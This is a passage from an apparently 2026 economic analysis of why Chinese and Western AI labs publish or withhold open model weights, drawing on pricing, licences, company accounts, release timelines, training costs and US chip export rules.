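The last gain matters most to companies that are short of chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions a few days after it launched Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly eyes IPO after Kimi K3 success*. After the earlier K2.5 release, some business customers had offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in spending to get priority. A developer that is short of chips loses no sale when a host serves a customer the developer could not have served. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the American host Fireworks supplies the computing and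 Microsoft handles the billing. Moonshot gets users who know its model and may later buy from it directly. If Moonshot had enough chips to serve these users itself, though, the same hosts would be taking its customers.

### What publishing can cost

The largest commercial threat comes from other companies that host the model. A host only has to cover the cost of running the model, so in theory competition among hosts pushes the price down to that cost and leaves the developer nothing to put towards training its next model.

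*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared the prices of popular open models across hosts in May 2026 and found most of them within 5% of the developer's own. Hosts may prefer not to compete on price, or developers may already charge too little for anyone to undercut them. The same study found that speed and maximum request length varied from host to host. According to *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), answer quality varies too, and a host can be good at one task and poor at another. Customers who can't easily tell which hosts are reliable have a reason to stay with the developer. The developer may not keep this advantage, because the same paper presents software that continually tests hosts on each kind of task. In a live trial, the software moved requests from an expensive host to a much cheaper one that had passed its tests.

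Model developers lose fewer customers to self-hosting. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that only a small part of the market can turn published weights into a working service, because doing so requires specialised chips, trained staff and ways to test and monitor the model. Consistent with this, Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and that respondents named infrastructure cost as an obstacle more often than any other.

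Publishing also helps competitors build their own models. They can fine-tune the weights, train a smaller model on the outputs without paying for access, or copy the design. Moonshot's Kimi K2, published in July 2025, had an architecture close to the one DeepSeek published with its V3 model. Much of that help came from DeepSeek's technical paper, which a company could withhold and still release the weights. Keeping weights secret doesn't fully prevent copying either. US officials accuse Moonshot of using Anthropic's closed model Fable to help create Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*.

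A company that publishes weights may also face lawsuits and government action if someone uses the model to do harm. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 disclaims liability for any damages. This disclaimer may bind the person who accepts the licence, but the victim of a cyberattack never accepted it. Closed developers face lawsuits too, but they can cut off a dangerous user. Governments may also act before any harm occurs. Reuters reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, which could cost the company its American customers.

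### The publishing condition

Lerner and Tirole proposed a simple test for companies that own a program. A company should release the code if the extra profit on complementary products is larger than the profit it gives up on the program itself. They expected the temptation to be strongest for companies too small to compete in the program's market or falling behind its leader. With a term added for misuse and regulation, the test for an AI developer is to publish when

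R_o + B − L > R_c

R_c is what the company would earn from the model by keeping it exclusive, and R_o is what it would still earn from the model after publishing the weights. B is the value of side benefits, such as cloud sales, adoption and easier fundraising. L is the expected cost of misuse and regulation. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10 billion loss gives an L of $100 million.

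The table applies the condition to three cases. All the figures are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Case | R_o | B | L | R_o + B − L | R_c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 120 | 150 | 20 | 250 | 200 | Publish |
| Leader | 250 | 200 | 100 | 350 | 900 | Keep closed |
| Same leader, after a rival publishes an equal model | 250 | 200 | 100 | 350 | 300 | Publish |

The leader would gain more than the follower from publishing (350 against 250), but it keeps its model closed because it would also lose much more. Customers will pay a high price for a model that nobody else can offer. The follower's customers already have good alternatives, so exclusivity is worth little to the follower. In the third case, the leader's model is as good as before, but customers can now get an equal one from any host, so the leader loses two thirds of its exclusive revenue.

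The third case is the least certain because it holds the other terms fixed. As the second company to publish, the leader would probably get less attention than the first, and it would stay closed if its side benefits fell from 200 to below 150. But L might fall too, since an attacker who can already download an equal model gains little from a second one.

Being the only supplier of a model also becomes less valuable as the model ages. A company can therefore sell exclusive access for a few months, then publish the weights once better models have taken most of the model's customers. This would explain why xAI and Meta published some models only after launching better ones.

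Habibi tested a similar idea on actual releases. When a new model scored 10 points higher than the best existing open model on a 100-point benchmark, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Large technology companies were more likely to publish than other businesses, other things being equal. Both results fit the condition, since a lead raises R_c and a large company has more products that a better model can improve. But the results are correlations, and they cover only models released by early 2025. A developer might also withhold a much better model because it is more dangerous.

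Habibi's theoretical model predicts that companies owning a moderate share of the products in which a technology is useful are the most likely to publish it. A small company has few products that would benefit from outsiders' improvements, so it prefers to sell access at once. A company that owns most of the products can make the improvements itself and gains little from outside help. AI has so many uses that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the products, which puts them in the middle group.

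The condition treats publishing as a yes-or-no choice, although developers can choose how much to release. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) allows any degree of openness, including levels that fall short of an official definition of open source. Xu and colleagues also let the developer set its price at the same time. In their economic model, a customer such as a maker of coding tools adapts a developer's AI model to its product and learns how best to use it. Openness makes the AI model easier to adapt, but it also makes it easier for the customer to switch when a competing developer arrives later.

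How open the developer makes the model and what fee it charges depend on how much the customer learns that is useful only with that model. If the customer learns little of this kind, the developer can't keep the customer anyway, so it opens the model fully and charges a high fee while it can. If the customer learns more, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, so the developer restricts openness to make leaving harder. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to draw the customer in and can be more open again, though not fully.

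In this economic model, a developer with loyal customers might become more open because it no longer fears losing them, so commercial success need not lead to closure. However, the developer collects a fee for every use, however open its AI model is, so hosts can't sell the AI model without paying. That fits a licence with revenue sharing better than a free release, where the main problem is hosts selling the AI model without paying the developer.

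### Why openness and closure can each sustain themselves

Because R_c depends on what others have published, one company's decision affects the next company's. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two equally good labs would each earn 600 from an exclusive model if the other stays closed, and 300 if the other publishes. Publishing is worth 350 to each in either case. Each lab therefore does better by matching the other, staying closed if the other is closed (600 against 350) and publishing if the other publishes (350 against 300). So both labs staying closed can last, and so can both publishing, even though the labs, costs and technology are the same.

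If one lab publishes for any reason, the other's best choice immediately switches from closed to open, so a small change can have a large effect. An observer could easily mistake years of closure or openness for a settled fact about the industry.

Such a switch is less likely than the arithmetic implies, because the lab that moves first has to give up 600 for 350, and a follower that catches up with the leaders then has the same reason to stay closed. So a switch to openness at the frontier needs a company that gets unusually large side benefits from publishing, perhaps one that sells chips or has a government behind it. A switch to closure would take time to affect customers, because published weights remain available and keep holding prices down until closed models have moved well past them. Labs could all decide to stop publishing within a few weeks, but the commercial reward would build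 up over months.

The current leaders have not yet acted like the leader in the third case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still keep their flagship models closed, even though Moonshot has published models that beat theirs on some tests. If the condition is right, either their customers don't see the open models as equal, or the side benefits are too small to matter to them.

### Evidence from usage and prices

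*State of AI* (2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of different models. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that models process.) It found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were expensive and heavily used, while DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen handled large amounts of work at low prices. Usage responded only weakly to price. Customers with important tasks kept paying for closed models when much cheaper ones existed, which would keep R_c high for the leaders.

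Usage has since moved a long way towards open models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were open, according to Mozilla, and on 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the open share of tokens at Vercel, which runs a similar service, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August.

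These shares overstate the commercial shift. They leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who use a routing service are more likely than others to be looking for a low price. They also count all tokens equally, though prices differ widely. In early August, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5 and $0.28 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so DeepSeek had to sell about 179 tokens to match the revenue from one of Anthropic's. When a model is open, some of the revenue also goes to the companies that host it.

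DeepSeek then raised its prices. It had launched V4-Pro in April at $3.48 per million output tokens with a temporary 75% discount, which it made permanent in May, according to Codersera's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent* (2026). From 16 August it charged $3.96 for V4-Pro at busy times and half that at other times, up from $0.87. The price of V4-Flash rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at busy times. Z.ai had already raised prices by 30% in February, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), although Mozilla calls DeepSeek's increase the first list-price rise for an open model.

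DeepSeek evidently thought it could more than quadruple its peak price without losing most of its customers to other companies that host its models. It would lose them if those hosts were perfect substitutes and had chips to spare. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", and *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* (Xu, 2026) links the increase to demand for computing power. When every seller is short of chips, hosts can take few of the developer's customers, so its revenue is safer. The old price may also have been too low to cover costs. Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) describes DeepSeek as having to balance its reputation for low prices against its need to make money, and the company was raising funds and preparing to sell shares at the time.

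So the price rise is good evidence that publishing weights does not eliminate a developer's revenue. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because more chips would give hosts the capacity they now lack. V4-Pro's peak price was also only 14% above DeepSeek's April list price, and its off-peak price was still well below that list price.

### The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax

Two Chinese developers that have published weights are listed in Hong Kong and must disclose their finances. One of them, Z.ai, had revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. Sales through its API and online platform made up 86.5% of that revenue. Its average API price roughly doubled from the start of the year, while usage of the platform grew more than fortyfold. Publishing its models therefore did not destroy Z.ai's own market.

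But Z.ai kept only about 25 of every 100 yuan it earned from the platform and API after paying the direct costs, chiefly computing. Its older business of installing models on customers' own machines had a higher gross margin, 48.8% in 2025, but shrank by a fifth. This weakens the argument that open developers can support themselves by selling complements, because Z.ai's growth came from selling access to its models, where it competes with hosts, while the services around them became less important.

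MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Total revenue rose from $30.4 million to $116.6 million, and revenue from the company's platform and business services was eight times as high as a year earlier. MiniMax kept 17.9% of its revenue after direct costs.

Neither company's gross profit comes close to covering its research. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in six months, more than eight times its gross profit, and MiniMax spent $297 million, fourteen times its gross profit. Z.ai lost 2.07 billion yuan and MiniMax $358 million. Whether investors will keep funding these losses depends on training costs and capital, but the accounts already put a limit on R_o. At these margins, selling access to published models does not pay for developing new ones, and both companies keep going through a side benefit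 of publishing weights, their ability to raise money.

The accounts don't show whether publishing was a mistake, because nobody knows what either company would have earned with closed models. Z.ai might have charged more or had far fewer customers outside China.

### Charging the hosts

Some developers now use their licences to recover part of what they lose to hosts. MiniMax did this most directly, by limiting free use of its M2.7 model to non-commercial purposes. BestHub, a technology site, attributes the restriction to Chinese cloud companies that sold cheap coding subscriptions based on other companies' open models.

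Moonshot's licence is more selective. Anyone can download Kimi K3, change it and use it internally for free. But a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. The limit counts all revenue, not just revenue from Kimi, so it covers Amazon, Microsoft and Google however little Kimi they sell. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" and predicts that almost every cloud platform that resells models will exceed it. The licence for the earlier K2.5 required only that very large products display the model's name.

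Moonshot has asked the three American cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from services based on K3, according to Reuters, and has already signed similar agreements with smaller hosts. Alibaba also plans to ask major users of its open Qwen3.8-Max for a share, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*. Alibaba had generally let companies run its open models for free, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model*.

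A revenue share raises R_o in the condition. Suppose that hosts sell $200 million worth of the invented follower's model and pay the follower 30%. Its R_o rises from 120 to 180, which raises the value of publishing from 250 to 310. Closure would then pay better only if the follower became successful enough for its exclusive value to exceed 310. The leader would still do better by staying closed, even with the same share. If hosts sold $600 million worth of its model, the extra $180 million would raise the value of publishing to 530, far below 900.

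Users pay more under this arrangement because it weakens price competition. Seven hosts offered Kimi K3 on OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights, and Willison (2026) found that most charged the same as Moonshot. A host that owes Moonshot 30% of its sales has little room to charge less. The licence can't be the whole explanation, since hosts were already matching official prices in May, before Moonshot introduced these terms.

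Moonshot also has to collect the money. Reuters reports that Moonshot's talks with the American companies had not resolved how to split the revenue or how to audit the number of tokens each host sells. Moonshot can't see what happens on Amazon's computers, so it would depend on Amazon's records or on an inspector both sides accept. A US blacklisting could stop American hosts from paying at all. Moonshot would then earn revenue only from its own service and from hosts elsewhere, and would have less reason to publish its next flagship model.

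## Do Chinese labs keep publishing as they near the frontier?

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the forecast depends largely on a few companies. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) reports that 22 Chinese models placed ahead of gpt-oss-120b, then the best American open model, in a December 2025 ranking based on users' votes. The only other non-Chinese model in the top 25 came from Mistral. Amazon and Meta have since published stronger models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still leads among open models.

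The history of the Western labs suggested that companies publish their models while they trail and keep their best ones closed once they lead or have something valuable to sell. Five Chinese labs provide another test of this pattern: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax. All of them have published large models while selling access to them.

### How Chinese labs became open

Most of the five labs became open only recently. During 2024, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax sold their strongest language models only as closed services, though Alibaba and Z.ai also published smaller ones. The exception was DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that it would not switch to closed models, and that he saw open source as more of a cultural practice than a commercial one. He also thought secrecy gave a company only a temporary advantage.

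Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took nearly the opposite view early that year. He told Tencent News that opening a leading model would probably make no sense, and that laggards were more likely to open theirs because those models were worth little if kept closed. This is the contingency argument, and Yang later had to decide whether to open a strong model of his own.

The start-ups changed course in 2025. MiniMax published its first large open-weight model in January, days before DeepSeek released R1, and its founder, Yan Junjie, said he would have released open models from the start if he could choose again. Moonshot followed with Kimi K2 in July and Z.ai with GLM-4.5 later that month. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's most prominent defenders of closed models, published its Ernie 4.5 models in June. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute part of this shift to competitive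 pressure from the success of free models with generous licences.

All these companies trailed the American leaders when they began releasing their models' weights, as one would expect from Yang's argument. Their decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 are more informative, because some of them had nearly caught up by then.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group, says independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

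In its launch post for Kimi K3, Moonshot conceded that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall, but it had nearly caught up on some tasks. Moonshot reported that, in its tests, K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and well ahead of GPT 5.6 Sol at rewriting low-level programs to run faster on AI chips. An early version of K3 had already done most of Moonshot's work of this kind. By publishing the model, Moonshot would be giving competitors a tool that it used to build AI.

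Moonshot sold access to K3 from the first day and promised to release the weights by 27 July. It said it was using the time to settle technical details with hosts and with the people who maintain the software for running models. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that it published the weights on the promised date. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that it also released tools to make the model run more efficiently and reliably. Moonshot could have kept its promise without releasing these tools, which suggests it had other reasons to publish.

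Demand for K3 exceeded what Moonshot could supply, yet Moonshot still published the model after 11 days. This is strong evidence against the claim that labs stop publishing once they have a model good enough to sell. It doesn't rule out the stricter claim that labs stop publishing when they take the lead, because K3 was in third place.

Moonshot might also have gained little by waiting. Five days after K3's launch, TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported that Alibaba had previewed a model of similar size and would release its weights soon. Within a month, Z.ai launched a model that tied with K3 on a major index. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, customers could have gotten something comparable elsewhere within a few weeks, so by the publishing condition, Moonshot gave up little exclusive value by releasing it.

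Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer to the leaders. In its launch post, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It announced the model in Beijing on 24 October and released the weights on 4 November. Near-parity on an important coding test therefore did not lead Moonshot to withhold the weights, although the model was still well behind on other tests.

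Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It had removed hacking-related material from the new model's training data, which lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%. This limit is easy to keep while stronger models already exist. If Moonshot took the lead, it would have to weaken its model further or withhold it. It would also have a commercial reason to withhold it, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a decision to do so was made for safety or for profit.

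### Z.ai and DeepSeek

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in two weeks, after evaluating the model's safety and working to limit its usefulness for attacks (杨, 2026, *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*). It released the weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, cites Z.ai's figure of 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which Z.ai described as level with K3 and in the same class as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

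On the harder version of that index, introduced in October, the best published models scored far behind the closed leaders, so GLM-5.3 was probably weaker than its earlier score implied. But Z.ai had to decide in August whether to publish GLM-5.3, and it released the weights after telling customers that it had a frontier model.

GLM-5.3 was ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one skill, finding security flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reproduces Z.ai's own results on CyberGym, a test of that skill, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 against 83.8 for Fable 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was worse than both at turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai said it held the weights back at first because these abilities had developed faster than it expected. It released them after two weeks, although it had a lead to protect and could have cited the security risk as a reason to keep them closed. This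 suggests that labs don't always close as soon as they pass the leaders in something valuable.

DeepSeek has been the most consistent publisher of the five, but it has also been further from the frontier than Moonshot. On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash, the smallest model in a new family, and reported that it beat the older flagship, V4-Pro. DeepSeek began phasing out V4-Pro and planned to move its users to V4.1-Flash until a larger V4.1-Pro was ready. It put the V4.1-Flash weights on Hugging Face on launch day under its usual MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. An updated version in October had the same licence.

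Liang's promise has therefore held for more than two years, but it has been fairly easy to keep because DeepSeek's flagships have trailed the frontier by several months. A V4.1-Pro that matched the best closed models would test his conviction much better than anything DeepSeek has released.

### Alibaba closes its flagship again

On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched its strongest Qwen model, Qwen4-Max, as a closed model that customers can use only through Alibaba's own services. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Alibaba promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models in the announcement but didn't mention publishing Max. Alibaba could still publish it later, but it announced that it would open its previous flagship before that model launched.

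Only one earlier Qwen model of Qwen4-Max's class had been open, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the decision with earlier Qwen flagships. 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* traces two product lines, one of open models and one of larger, closed Max models, back to the first generation of Qwen. In 2025, for example, Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max only through its API and compared it with the smaller, open Qwen2.5-72B.

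The exception was Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba launched it on 3 August 2026 and released the weights late on 12 August, the first time it had done so for a Max model, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). Even then, Alibaba's cloud version had business features that the download lacked. The timing suggests that K3 pushed Alibaba to release the weights, or at least to release them sooner. Three months later, Alibaba returned to its old policy.

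Alibaba's stated policy has been more open than its practice. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that Qwen would follow an open route and become the Android of the AI era. Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max as a closed model at the same event.

Qwen4-Max doesn't fit the claim about followers and leaders well, because Alibaba closed it even though it was not in the lead. By PyTorchKR's count, it came first on 4 of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's own announcement, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 came first on the other 12. Stan reports that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Kimi K3.1, which had been publicly downloadable for 12 days, scored 67.2. Under the publishing condition, a model with a free and often better competitor should be worth little as an exclusive product.

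One possible answer is that Alibaba's cloud business benefits from any good open model, not only its own. Feng reports that Alibaba's cloud unit had adapted a system built on its own chips to work with Kimi K3. Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot. It can therefore earn money from running Kimi and keep Qwen4-Max for customers who want something they can't get from another cloud. If so, owning a cloud gives a company less reason to publish its own flagship than the argument from complements suggests, at least while another company is publishing good models.

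Qwen4-Max also has a new design, whereas Qwen3.8-Max was an enlarged version of a design Alibaba had already published. Alibaba says the average cost of a task on its internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67, and it might want to keep competitors from copying whatever lowered it. But if the smaller Qwen4 models share the design, publishing them will reveal much of it.

### Longer waits and stricter licences

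The table compares the main releases. In 2025, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai typically published weights on launch day. By the summer of 2026, a wait of 9 to 14 days had become normal at every lab except DeepSeek.

| Model | Launch | Weights available | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | Same day | None |
| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | Same day | None |
| GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | Same day | None |
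| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 11 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | 12 August | 9 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August | 14 days |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | Same day | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October 2026 | 4 November | 11 days |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | No promise | – |

These waits are too short to matter much to revenue, and Z.ai and Moonshot gave practical reasons for theirs. The licences have changed more. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues wrote that Chinese developers were moving towards more permissive terms. DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3 but released R1 under the MIT licence. Alibaba had moved from a research-only licence on some Qwen2.5 models to Apache 2.0 for Qwen3.

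In 2026 that trend reversed at four of the five labs. Moonshot's licence for K2 had asked companies to display the model's name if their product had more than 100 million monthly users or earned more than $20 million a month. The K3 licence lowers the revenue limit to $20 million a year, one-twelfth of the K2 limit, and hosts above it need Moonshot's agreement. Alibaba wrote its own licence for Qwen3.8-Max. Z.ai, which had used the MIT licence for GLM-4.5, now requires a safety review before any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion offers GLM-5.3 as a service. That threshold applies to Amazon, Microsoft and Google but to almost no independent host.

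MiniMax went furthest by reserving commercial use of M2.7, although it was neither the strongest of the five nor close to leading the field. Like Qwen4-Max, M2.7 counts against the idea that only leaders restrict their models. A struggling company may need revenue more urgently than a successful one, and MiniMax was spending far more on research than it earned.

### Why they publish, and what would happen at parity

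Four explanations for Chinese openness are common, and they lead to different forecasts for a lab that draws level with Anthropic or OpenAI.

If the founders publish from conviction, they should keep publishing once they reach parity, promptly and on generous terms. DeepSeek's record fits this, but the other four labs' licences do not. Conviction probably still plays some part elsewhere. Meinhardt and colleagues note that researchers at these labs see open release as a way to earn credibility in the global AI community, and a company that stopped releasing its models openly might lose some of them. But Moonshot's founder had argued against opening leading models, and his circumstances seem more likely to have changed than his principles.

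A second explanation is that foreign customers are unwilling to send their data to a Chinese company. Open weights avoid this problem, since a European bank can run Kimi on its own machines or buy it from an American host. A better model doesn't remove the distrust, so Chinese labs that want foreign business should keep publishing even at parity, and should try to charge the foreign hosts, as Moonshot does. This explanation doesn't easily account for Alibaba's decision, because Alibaba also wants customers abroad. It may have judged that its customers in China were worth more, or that enough foreigners would use its cloud. Figures for each lab's revenue at home and abroad from its newest model would help settle this.

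The shortage of chips leads to a different forecast, that a lab should publish until it has enough chips, whatever its rank, because until then it loses little business to other companies that host its models. This fits the differences between the labs better than rank does. Alibaba, which has the most computing power of the five, is the one that closed its flagship. Moonshot, which had to turn subscribers away, published. When DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, it invited organisations with about 2,000 graphics chips to contact it about deploying the model on a large scale. A company with plenty of its own chips would have less reason to do that.

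DeepSeek's release also shows the limits of this explanation. V4.1-Flash needs a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation to store the text it is working on, and DeepSeek cut prices because it could serve more people at lower cost. It still published the weights on the first day and let any host sell access to the model without paying DeepSeek. Either the shortage was still severe, or DeepSeek would have published without one.

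Finally, a company preparing to sell shares may publish to attract attention. This would have given Moonshot good reason to release K3 and K3.1 Pro, because it was planning to list in Hong Kong and competitors were gaining on it. *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) notes that Z.ai and DeepSeek had moved up the leaderboards since July. If this is the motive, labs should become less open after listing. Of the two labs that listed in January 2026, MiniMax restricted its licence, but Z.ai published its best model seven months after listing. A listed company still cares about its share price, so it may keep seeking attention.

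Meinhardt and colleagues attribute Chinese labs' open releases to the developers' own beliefs, their commercial interests and government encouragement, and stress that the companies differ. Alibaba could use its models to sell cloud services, whereas DeepSeek and Z.ai had no large computing infrastructure and relied on partners to deploy theirs. They also doubt that companies can keep making money indirectly from free models. Their account, written almost a year before Qwen4-Max, holds up well, because Alibaba, which had its own infrastructure, was the first to withdraw its flagship from open release.

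On this evidence, a lab's computing capacity and its rivals' releases predict whether it will publish better than its distance from the frontier does. Open releases therefore look safer in the near term than they would if labs stopped publishing only once they led, since Moonshot and Z.ai could probably reach parity and still lack the chips to serve their customers. The longer term looks less safe, because those labs might stop publishing as they gain capacity, even if they never lead. This conclusion rests on few cases, though, and the most important, Qwen4-Max, is less than three weeks old.

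Moonshot's first flagship after its listing should be especially informative. If Moonshot has raised billions of dollars, bought more computing power and still publishes, the explanations based on chips and share sales will both look weaker. Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max will matter too. If Alibaba publishes it once a successor is on sale, it would be doing what Meta and xAI do, releasing models openly only after it has stopped selling them as its best.

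## Can open-weight developers afford to keep up?

Open release near the frontier could end without any lab deciding to stop publishing weights. This would happen if Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai kept releasing their models but slipped from three months behind the closed leaders to nine. To avoid that, they have to pay for training, get enough chips and continue learning from the leaders' closed models.

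### Money

Frontier training runs are quickly getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so costs rise more slowly than compute, by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, a frontier run two years from now would cost about twelve times as much as one today.

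Open-weight developers have avoided most of this cost by training with much less compute. The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates for six models, with their scores on its capabilities index. Epoch AI calls the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
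| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | – |

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with less than half the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier. Five months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute. But the compute gap is growing. The compute DeepSeek used to train its flagship models roughly tripled over sixteen months, a rate of about 2.2 times a year, while frontier training compute grew fivefold a year.

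The final training run is also only part of the cost, because labs use most of their compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found this was true even of MiniMax and Z.ai, which could have saved money by copying what others had discovered. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as those two companies combined.

If compute grows fivefold a year and nothing else matters, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 17 months behind (log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.4 years). The measured lag is closer to four months. Better training methods, which spread between labs, explain part of the difference, and distillation may explain more.

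Open-weight developers can't pay for much of this from sales. Mozilla reported in July that open models accounted for about a third of usage but only 4% of revenue. Z.ai's revenue has grown faster than frontier training costs, but its research spending is still more than eight times its gross profit. If its revenue kept growing fivefold a year at the same margin, and its research spending grew 3.5-fold a year to keep pace with the frontier, gross profit would take about six years to cover research. By then, Z.ai would need more than a trillion dollars in revenue every six months.

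So the money has to come from investors, and some open developers have raised a lot of it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led a 50 billion yuan round (about $7 billion) in which major institutions, including the Chinese government, put in 30 billion, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Liang kept full voting control. Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai's market value at times passed a trillion Hong Kong dollars ($127.6 billion), although its revenue the year before was only $106 million. Its shares then fell 40% in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

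That fall is a warning to any open developer that relies on its share price for funding, because a competitor's free model can cut off that funding within a week. Over the next year, though, a lack of money is more likely to reduce the number of developers trailing DeepSeek and Moonshot than to stop either of them. Getting chips is a more immediate problem for both companies.

### Chips

The United States bars Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips, the current standard for training frontier models, to Chinese companies. Chinese developers got them anyway, by buying smuggled chips or renting chips in other countries. Renting was legal and became the more popular route after the US cracked down on smuggling about a year ago, according to reporting by The Information, as summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside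 China, and this access was vital to training Kimi K3.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the existing limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The limit is 12 million units of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, is rated at about 15,800 units, so this equals roughly 760 H100s, far too few for a frontier developer.

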